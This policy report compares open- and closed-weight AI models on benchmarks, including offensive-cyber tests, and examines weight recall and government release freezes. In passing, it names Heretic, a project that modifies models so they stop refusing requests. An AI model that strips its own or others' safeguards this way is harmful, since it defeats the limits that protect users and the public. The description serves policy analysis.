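A test on an unusual subject avoids some of this problem, since few developers are likely to have trained for it. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos from three IKEA furniture builds. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months. But with only 60 photos, chance could move a score by about ten points either way if each photo counts as one right or wrong answer, which equals roughly two months of progress at that pace.

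Closed developers also tune their models to benchmarks, so tuning hides part of the lag only if open developers do more of it. The WeirdML team suspects they do, because large closed companies have more varied data, have more paying customers to learn from, and depend less on benchmark scores to attract attention. If so, the lag on ordinary work could be even longer than on private benchmarks, but the team presents this as speculation.

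### Do open models lose ground on long tasks?

AISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that the lag is longer on whole attacks, at almost seven months, than on single skills, at four. On the cyber range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI gives the whole-attack comparison less weight because it uses few ranges. A stall also doesn't show whether a model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

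Software tests provide some evidence that open models are not weak at long tasks in general. GLM-5.3 ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. In Z.ai's own hacking tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent at detecting vulnerabilities, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8, but at building exploits it scored 54.4 and Mythos scored 78.0, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Open developers may well keep up on long tasks in the areas they concentrate on, such as coding, and fall behind elsewhere.

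METR's time horizons would be a natural way to settle this, but METR has tested few open models. When louismegatron checked, it had tested no Chinese models on its current task set. On the older set, Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, could handle tasks of about an hour, roughly the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, which is based on METR data, may therefore rest on very few recent open models.

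louismegatron also argues that Chinese models can match the best American ones on these tasks if they try twice, and still cost less. A model that succeeds with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in n tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 30 per cent a try, two tries give 51 per cent. This assumes that attempts are independent, which fails when a model lacks a skill and makes the same mistake every time. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt.

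The argument works better for hacking, where success is usually obvious. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. If Kimi's true rate is one in ten, ten fresh runs have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, about the same as a single run of those closed models. Retries can also be cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Comparing models at equal numbers of attempts can therefore overstate the lag at equal cost, although V4-Pro's low price doesn't help with steps it can never complete.

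The length of each attempt matters too. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it was given up to ten million tokens (pieces of text it reads or writes) on hacking tasks it had failed. A tight limit could make the lag look longer or shorter, depending on which models would gain more from extra tokens. AISI checked this for its single-skill tests by raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and using its full set of 96 tasks. Each open model still matched the same closed ones.

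### Can faulty set-ups explain the lag?

An open model can score poorly because its host compresses the weights too much or has a bug in its software, and the drop in performance can be hard to spot. The risk is greatest on private benchmarks. METR, the WeirdML team and Epoch AI (for FrontierMath) send their questions to outside hosts that promise not to keep them, because using a Chinese developer's API could leak the questions. Faults at those hosts would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

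CAISI avoided this by downloading the weights and running them on servers it controlled. It reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond and, for GLM-5.2, on a mathematics test, and still found lags of eight and six months, so bad hosts can't account for most of the longer lag. They could still account for some of it in other tests. CAISI's check also used short questions, so it might miss a fault that appears only when a model works with tools for hours.

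Prompts can affect scores as much as software does. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best results from open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

Government testers also switch off the closed models' filters to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, whereas AISI found that safeguards barely restricted the open models. For hacking, the lag in what the public can do with open models is therefore shorter than the lag in ability, and an open model may already be more useful for some requests.

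### The models nobody can buy

All these estimates depend on which closed models the testers count. Closed developers use new models internally before launch, and sometimes offer them only to selected customers or not at all. In July 2026 scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because the legal position on releasing them was uncertain.

Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected organisations got the model on 7 April, and the public got Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI and gives 160 for Fable 5, so the public waited about two months longer than the selected organisations for similar ability. If an open model matched that level on 9 December, it would be six months behind the public frontier, eight months behind what selected organisations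 had, and up to nine and a half months behind what Anthropic's staff had. The last figure is the least certain because the February version may have been weaker.

Open developers hold models back too. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launch, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's by two weeks for safety work. Both companies presumably used their models internally before that. Only the extra time that closed developers hold models back, compared with open developers, adds to the true lag between laboratories. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States might account for a month of that extra time.

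A withheld model, like a public release, can widen the capability gap without changing the lag. On ExploitBench, the exploit-writing test on which Kimi K3 fell short, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21, GPT-5.5 at 41 and Mythos Preview at 57. Counting the withheld Mythos Preview widens the gap from 20 points to 36. The effect varies by skill. On PortBench, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 78, nearly matching Mythos Preview's 80.

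scaling01 also tried to forecast when Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score. The trend in July pointed to March 2027, eleven months after the launch, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind at the time. GLM-5.3's results on exploits suggest that this was too slow for at least one skill.

A lag of six to eight months seems a better estimate than Epoch's general figure of four for work that developers haven't prepared their models for. The table gives the main estimates. Its last column excludes unreleased models, and counting them would lengthen nearly every lag in it.

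| Estimate | Date | Domain | Method | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka: 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | general | one fixed index | too short; popular skills count heavily |
| Epoch AI: 4 months | May 2026 | general | ECI, with allowance for noise | too short; 6 months without the allowance |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware: 4.4 months | September 2026 | task length | trend lines through METR data | unclear; few open models |
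| AISI: 4 to 5 months | July 2026 | single cyber skills | 70 tasks, five attempts each | slightly too long; little effort to improve open models' scores |
| AISI: almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | whole cyber attacks | simulated networks, ten runs | unclear; few networks |
| *Import AI 452*: 5.7 months (GLM-5) | 2026 | cyber task length | 291 tasks with human time estimates | unclear; depends on token limits |
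| Lee and Barry: 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | cyber | cyber version of the ECI | unclear; Anthropic's exploit test suggests less |
| CAISI: 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | May 2026 | five fields | nine benchmarks, own servers | too long if another open model was stronger |
| CAISI: 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | four fields | nine benchmarks, own servers | too long for public use of cyber skills; closed models' filters off |
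| Epoch AI: 7 months | September 2026 | furniture assembly | 60 photos | about two months either way |
| WeirdML team: 4 to 6 months | May 2026 | nine public benchmarks | time between threshold crossings | too short for unfamiliar work |
| WeirdML team: 8 to 10 months | May 2026 | eight private benchmarks | time between threshold crossings | too long; older gaps and possible host faults |

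## Can weights that have been published be recalled?

Nobody can recall published weights once other people have copied them. A developer can delete its download page, but in the three best-known cases people could still get the model elsewhere. The largest models are a partial exception. Few people own a machine that can run them, so most users depend on companies that a government can regulate.

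### Why deleting the original doesn't help

Published weights are ordinary files. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one takes only disk space and transfer time. A copy also runs without a connection to the developer, who can't switch it off and usually doesn't know who has it.

Closed models, by contrast, can be withdrawn. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to offer Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for all its customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Fable came back on 1 July (National Law Review, *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*). If the Chinese government sent Moonshot a similar letter about Kimi K3, Moonshot could close its API the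 same day, but an American company running a downloaded copy would be unaffected.

Many copies are on sites in different countries. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, a Chinese site that Qwen's instructions recommend to people who can't reach Hugging Face. By mid-2026, Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, according to National Law Review. Far fewer copies must survive, because programs often download the same file repeatedly, but a complete recall would require finding all of them.

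People can also share weights without a download site. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, splits a file into pieces, and everyone who has received some pieces sends them on to others. There is no central server to shut down, and the download keeps working as long as the participants hold every piece between them. To check a stranger's copy, anyone can compute its hash, a short string that changes if even one number in the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the original.

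Hashes are much less useful for finding copies. A fine-tuned or compressed model keeps most of what the original learned, but its weights are different, so its hash is too. A site that deleted every file matching the original Qwen weights would miss nearly all of the 170,000 or more models that other developers have derived from them.

### Three attempts to withdraw a model

Meta had the strongest legal position of the three developers because it had never made its weights public. On 24 February 2023 it offered LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

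Meta responded quickly. Hugging Face's public log, *Takedown notices*, lists a notice from Meta dated 6 March. Hugging Face announced the request in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion attached to one of the copies, and asked both sides to comment. The uploader replied that they had meant no infringement and pointed to two other copies on the same site.

On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project for downloading the model. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network, which included many users' copies of the project. The affected user then filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright didn't cover the material. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores such material after 10 to 14 days unless the claimant goes to court. GitHub did restore it, and Meta appears to have taken no further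 legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*. Meta later released newer Llama models on broader terms, which gave it less reason to pursue copies of the old ones. The case is therefore weak evidence of how far a determined owner could have got in court, but by then the weights were circulating over BitTorrent anyway.

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and deleted it the same day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. They promised to release it again after the test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, and concluded that it could effectively never be removed.

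OctoAI, a commercial host, also had a copy. Its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how the company launched the model almost as fast as Microsoft withdrew it, and listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The name was accurate because Microsoft had made the model by fine-tuning an open-weight model from Mistral. Even if Microsoft had recalled every copy of its version, Mistral's original would still have been available for someone else to fine-tune.

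Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, had been public for much longer when the company Runway removed the model's Hugging Face page. This happened in August 2024, according to a warning from muhammad-mujtaba-ai in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*. Programs that fetched the model from the old address stopped working, but the fix was easy. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help with the missing page, another user pointed to a repository with the same content.

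Runway removed Stable Diffusion v1.5, but an exact copy survives in Comfy-Org's archive, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, which has a file with the same hash as Runway's original. On Hugging Face, the *SD v1.5* page of a community group that keeps old versions shows 2.36 million beside its main copy, probably the number of downloads in a month. Many of those would be automatic, so the figure isn't a count of users, but plenty of software evidently still relies on the model. The host DeepInfra still offered it on its *Stable-Diffusion-v1-5* page about a year after Runway removed it.

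All three developers were private companies that could not threaten uploaders with prison. A wartime government could, which would presumably make public copies rarer, but it would still have to find the copies people held privately.

### What the licences allow

A model's licence determines whether its developer has any legal basis for demanding that people delete their copies. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) gives Meta some basis. It lets anyone use, copy and modify the model free of charge, although companies that had more than 700 million monthly users at its release need separate permission. Meta may end the licence of anyone who breaches a term, and that person must then delete the model. The licence also ends for anyone who sues claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property. But Meta has reserved no right to end the licence for people who keep to the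 terms.

One of those terms requires users to comply with applicable laws, including trade compliance laws, and this could matter in a war. If the United States banned the use of Llama in an enemy country, continued use there might count as a breach, and Meta could demand that users delete the model. A laboratory in that country would probably ignore the demand, and the Californian courts named in the licence could do little about it.

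Meta can also restrict who gets a licence. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. Someone there who obtains the weights can still run them, at some legal risk.

Enforcement works best against people who publish under a known name. In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project whose software modifies models to stop them refusing requests. Heretic removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to its own account, relayed in AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. It then opened a mirror on Codeberg, a German code-sharing site, and began work on ways to keep its models available without relying on a single provider. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

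Alibaba has given up more control by publishing many Qwen models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, under the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence's copyright grant is "perpetual" and "irrevocable", according to SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, and it lets holders pass the model on. If Alibaba deleted Qwen3.5-9B, the licence would still allow anyone with a copy to upload it again, and Alibaba would have no good ground for a copyright takedown notice. It can choose different terms only for models it has yet to release. In April 2026 it offered Qwen3.6-Plus only as a hosted service and published the weights of the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, according to noze's *Qwen3.6*.

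DeepSeek's MIT licence is shorter and nearly as permissive. Its main condition is that people keep the copyright notice. It has no termination clause, but it also lacks the word "irrevocable", so DeepSeek's lawyers could try to argue that the company may withdraw it. That argument would be hard to win against people who had built products relying on the licence. Even if DeepSeek won, it would be in the position Meta was in in 2023, with a legal claim against copies it mostly couldn't find.

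All of this assumes that developers own a copyright in their weights, which is uncertain because a training program sets the numbers and copyright usually requires a human author. The llama-dl dispute could have tested this if Meta had sued. If weights have no copyright, Llama's licence might still bind people as a contract, but someone who got the file from a stranger could argue that they never agreed to it. A government could ban possession or use by law whether or not weights are copyrighted, and a developer's licence would not protect the holder.

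### How much memory a model needs

To find how many bytes of memory a model's weights take up, multiply the number of parameters by the bits used for each and divide by eight. At 4 bits each, 8 billion parameters take 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes (GB). The program running the model needs some more memory for the text it is working on, but an ordinary laptop with 16 GB has room for both.

Kimi K3, which is as large as K3.1 Pro, takes up 1,400 GB at 4 bits per weight. A common type of data-centre server has eight chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. Kimi K3 exceeds that by 272 GB, before counting the working memory needed to run it. The table compares it with smaller models.

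| Model | Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Share of one eight-chip server at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | under 1% |
| LLaMA, largest version | 65 billion | 130 GB | 33 GB | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB | 18% |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 408 GB | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 124% |

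Product listings are consistent with these figures. Qwen's page for its 397-billion-parameter model lists a Dell server with Nvidia H200 chips as a compatible machine. Each chip has 141 GB of memory, so eight can hold the model even at 16 bits per parameter.

There are ways round the limit for Kimi, but they have serious drawbacks. At 3 bits, the weights would take up 1,050 GB and just fit on one server, with some loss of quality and little memory to spare. A hobbyist could also keep the weights on a fast disk and read in only the parts needed for each word or piece of a word. For K3.1 Pro, the 104 billion parameters in use at a time take up 52 GB at 4 bits. A good consumer drive reads about 7 GB a second, so each piece would take around seven seconds, and a 500-piece answer about an hour. Keeping the most-used parts in memory would speed this up, but it would still be too slow for writing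 software.

Storing Kimi is far easier than running it. The compressed weights fit on a two-terabyte portable drive, and a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them in about 31 hours. Copies of the largest models will therefore probably survive in many places where nobody can use them properly.

### What a government could still reach

Download sites are the easiest target. Hugging Face is an American company and already removes files after copyright complaints. According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, if the uploader objects, the claimant has 14 US business days to sue before the site may restore the file. A government order could presumably skip that step. Taking Kimi off Hugging Face would mostly affect people who hadn't downloaded it yet, and ModelScope, a Chinese site, would also have to remove it. Neither government can easily force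 a site in the other's country to comply. If both acted, newcomers would be left with torrents and small sites abroad.

Orders to hosts would have a much larger effect on big models. A host is a registered business with a known data centre and paying customers, and several racks of servers are harder to hide than a drive. If the United States told its hosts to stop serving Kimi, most American users would lose it at once, though the weights would remain on thousands of disks and some users could turn to hosts in other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a US ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Regulators could find the company if it advertised that it used the model, but a private installation or a renamed fine-tuned version would be much harder to spot.

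A government can also limit who buys chips. These limits work slowly because chips already sold keep running for years, and they also affect permitted models, which can run on the same servers as Kimi. They would matter more in a long conflict, when owners needed to replace broken machines or wanted to serve more people. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. For the largest models, chips and hosts seem the most promising ones.

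None of these measures would take a private copy from someone who owns the hardware to run it. Anyone with a decent laptop can run an 8-billion-parameter model, but only states, large companies and the better-equipped universities can run Kimi K3, so a crackdown on hosts would affect small firms and hobbyists most and barely affect a rival government.

A release freeze alone would include none of these measures. A small firm worried that a stricter order might follow could download the weights in advance, and for the largest models it would also need its own servers.

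## Who could order a freeze, and how close have governments come?

No government had ordered a release freeze by early December 2026. China is the closest to being able to order one, because its companies must now register before they publish their strongest models, and officials could easily turn its planned licensing rules into a freeze. The US government has cut off access to closed models with a single letter, but stopping an American company from publishing weights would raise legal problems that the letter did not.

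### What China has proposed

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. According to JT&N, 23 of these are AI technologies, and the ministries would prohibit the export of six and require a licence for the other 17. The ministries have added to the list regularly since 2001, in recent years mostly to cover rare earths, magnets and battery materials (ChinaTalk, 2026), so they need no new law to control AI models.

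China's draft export controls would require a company to get a licence before exporting the weights or other core technology of a large model if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

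The training threshold would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models were over the parameter limit: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since become the fifth. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no models over the limit. A developer could avoid the parameter limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters.

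The top-ten threshold is much broader. A model could qualify through its overall performance, a specialised skill, its safety, its training efficiency or the number of requests it receives worldwide, so a cheap, popular model could need a licence even if it is well behind the frontier. The ministries don't name a body to do the ranking. The threshold would also be hard to apply to a model whose weights are published on launch day, because no outside tester would have ranked it before export. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out after its launch, which gave outsiders time to rank it.

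Training data could also bring a model under the rules. The ministries would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive category, and offered as a service. Models trained on less sensitive "important data" would need a licence. JT&N reports an exception for models trained on no more than 0.1 per cent important data, if the company meets several other conditions. Chinese developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders would struggle to check a refusal on these grounds.

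The ministries treat open releases more favourably than most other transfers:

| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreign users access through an API or app | no licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | licence |
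| Shares weights that are already public | no licence |

ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation that an automatic licence would let a company export practically as soon as it files. Kimi K3 would need no licence, because its weights are already public. Moonshot would need the automatic licence to upload its next large model, because that model would not yet be public.

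As drafted, the rules would barely slow most open releases. They would become a freeze if officials stopped granting the licences automatically. By then companies would already be telling the ministry what they planned to publish, and they would be unlikely to overturn a refusal in court. The columnist Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting models out for now while making clear that it can stop them.

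Automatic licences would not cover technologies on the prohibited list. That list includes AI that generates malicious code, if it meets specified thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A general model that is very good at writing exploits might be covered, which gives developers a reason to weaken that skill before releasing the model.

### How Chinese companies have responded

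The proposal has no legal force yet, but the duty to register began on 16 October and lasts until the final list takes effect. The duty covers companies that license technology for use abroad, and JT&N gives the licensing of model weights as an example. It also covers exports that were already under way on that date. Companies must judge for themselves whether a planned release falls under the rule.

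ChinaTalk found no interim registration with any earlier revision of the list, and thinks the ministries want better data before deciding what to license. The form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases. A company that registers tells the ministry about an export but does not have to wait for a licence.

So far companies have kept publishing. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome. State media have an interest in reassuring foreign users, so this report alone would be weak evidence. Moonshot's release of the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights in November is stronger evidence, because that model is well over the parameter limit.

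Revenue seems to explain Alibaba's move away from open flagships better than the new rules do, although the rules may have made the decision easier. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights and said that smaller, open versions would follow, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. But the move away from open flagships began with Qwen3-Max in September 2025, thirteen months before the announcement. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) connects the change to Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years.

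The effect on models' hacking skills is easier to see. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson link these changes to the proposed export ban. The timing is consistent with that, but Chinese developers had other reasons to act. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

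Public comments on the proposal closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list since. On 20 November, Akin wrote that it was still unsettled which technologies would be controlled and which activities companies would have to register. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also treats the list as a proposal.

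### The American rule that exempted open weights

The United States wrote controls on model weights almost two years before China did. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS would normally have refused licences for exports to countries outside a short list of allies.

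Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempted any model with "published" weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. BIS measured power by the number of operations used in training. If the strongest open model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model that took 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt even though it exceeded the control threshold. Each open release larger than the last would therefore have loosened the controls on closed models, and a release freeze would have stopped this.

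BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations. In mid-November 2026 it issued a new rule on remote access to advanced chips that also rescinds the old one. The rescission was due to take effect on publication, which BIS had scheduled for 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

### The June letter to Anthropic

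The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appears to be the first export control the United States has enforced on an AI model itself. Commerce sent the order to Anthropic in an unpublished letter three days after Fable's release. The letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on existing controls against foreign military and intelligence users, according to National Law Review.

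Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce eased the order on 26 June with a second letter, which let Anthropic open Mythos to listed organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Fable later returned for everyone with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions.

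Commerce could send a similar letter to Meta or Amazon about a new model, but the letter would have to arrive before the company put the weights online. Until then, the model is a private file, and giving a private file to foreigners is an ordinary export.

### The argument over Chinese models in July

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, American officials considered putting Chinese laboratories on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American hosts of Chinese open-weight models meet security requirements and accept liability for the models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. The Commerce Department had drafted rules a year earlier, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. The White House came to prefer banning particular models to a blanket ban, according to New York Times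 reporting cited in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

These options would have made it harder for American companies to use Chinese models, but none was a release freeze, and Moonshot could have kept publishing for everyone else. They might have discouraged use even without a ban. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, wrote that the government could create just enough legal risk for regulated companies to back away.

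On 24 July a group of companies published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter urging Washington to avoid premature restrictions on open models. The letter had 25 signatories at launch, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google signed later, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

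The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argue that a ban would be the wrong response. Attackers already use advanced AI, they say, and defenders need models of similar strength. They also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Many signatories have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Their argument may still be right, but these interests make the 270 signatures weaker evidence for it.

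Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Anthropic (2026)). He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses and the Chinese army could use a powerful model whether or not anyone published it.

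Amodei instead called for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He disagreed with the signatories about defence, writing that in biology an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. Critics see a commercial motive on this side too. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say greater scrutiny of open models could protect the largest laboratories from competition, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

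Mandatory testing is the closest any of these proposals came to a release freeze. If officials could stop companies from publishing models that failed, the freeze would apply only to dangerous models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that tests must be backed by a ban, which he would enforce through cloud companies and download sites such as Hugging Face. He also rejects the objection that tests are pointless because users can remove an open model's safety training, arguing that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This reply is only partly convincing, because only the developer of a closed model can respond with new filters.

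Within three weeks of the first reports of a possible crackdown, the White House had instead decided to test open models less than closed ones. On 4 August it told American AI companies that its new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. MacCarthy understands the exemption to include American open models too. At about the same time, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

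### Could an American freeze survive in court?

The first obstacle to a freeze on American releases is that the export regulations exempt published software and technology. Posting a file on a public website without limits on sharing counts as publishing. A developer who received a letter from the Commerce Department before a release could argue that uploading the weights is itself publishing and therefore exempt. The department could answer that the weights are still private until they are uploaded. The exemption would mean little if officials could always forbid the upload, but no court appears to have decided the question for model weights.

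Commerce could also rewrite the exemption. It already excludes some published files from it, including certain encryption software and, since 2020, files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make gun parts. The gun files are a useful precedent because, like weights, they are instructions for a machine more than text for people to read.

The November chip rule suggests that BIS is willing to stretch its powers. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority to such rentals. It then issued a rule on remote access anyway, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

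Congress has set a limit that BIS can't change. A 1988 amendment, widened in 1994, bars presidents from using the main emergency economic powers to block the import or export of "informational materials" such as books, films and news. The Export Control Reform Act mostly keeps this limit, with exceptions for some security controls. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the amendment to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. Whether model weights count as informational material is an open question.

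The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the other obstacle. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in Bernstein v. Department of Justice that encryption source code was speech and that export licensing of it was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the ruling is not binding. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

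Weights probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code. Programmers read source code to understand a method, but a person would learn little from reading 800 billion numbers. Developers could reply that researchers use software to study weights, and that the models produce text. A narrow order backed by evidence of a specific danger would have a reasonable chance in court, but a ban on every new model, including small and harmless ones, would be much harder to defend.

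Foreign developers have a weak claim to First Amendment rights for what they publish abroad. Americans who want to download their models have a stronger claim, because the Supreme Court has recognised a right to receive information from other countries.

A freeze could also set open models back before the courts finished reviewing it. In February 2026 a presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and a judge suspended parts of the action about four weeks later, according to National Law Review. Even if a court suspended a freeze that quickly, the four-week halt would add noticeably to the lag, because the best open models are only a few months behind the frontier.

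### What a war would add

War would give an American president relatively few new written powers over publication. The main emergency economic law is already available in peacetime because it requires only a declared national emergency. The Trading with the Enemy Act applies in wartime and would clearly cover a company that sold weights to an enemy laboratory. It less clearly covers posting them for the whole world, and the 1988 amendment limits the act's broadest power.

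A president could also try the Communications Act, which lets the government close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. Using it against a download site would be new and contested. The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill military orders first. Such orders could occupy a developer's engineers and computers, but the act does not clearly authorize the government to forbid publication.

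Congress could fill the gap quickly. In December 1941, less than two weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it gave President Roosevelt the power to censor communications with foreign countries. Judges would probably also be more cautious about blocking the government. The Supreme Court has long accepted that the government may stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime. Officials would argue that a model that can break into military networks is a similar case, and they might well win if they had good test results to support them.

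Secrecy orders fail once the information is public. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred The Progressive, an American magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. An order against Meta would fail in the same way if a foreign laboratory published an equally strong model.

### Which freezes are feasible?

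A single company can stop publishing whenever it likes, as Alibaba has done with its flagships. A voluntary halt by all the major developers is much less likely, because any company that kept publishing would pick up the others' users. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to withhold their products could also break antitrust law unless the government gave it legal protection. The July letter suggests that few American companies would want such an agreement.

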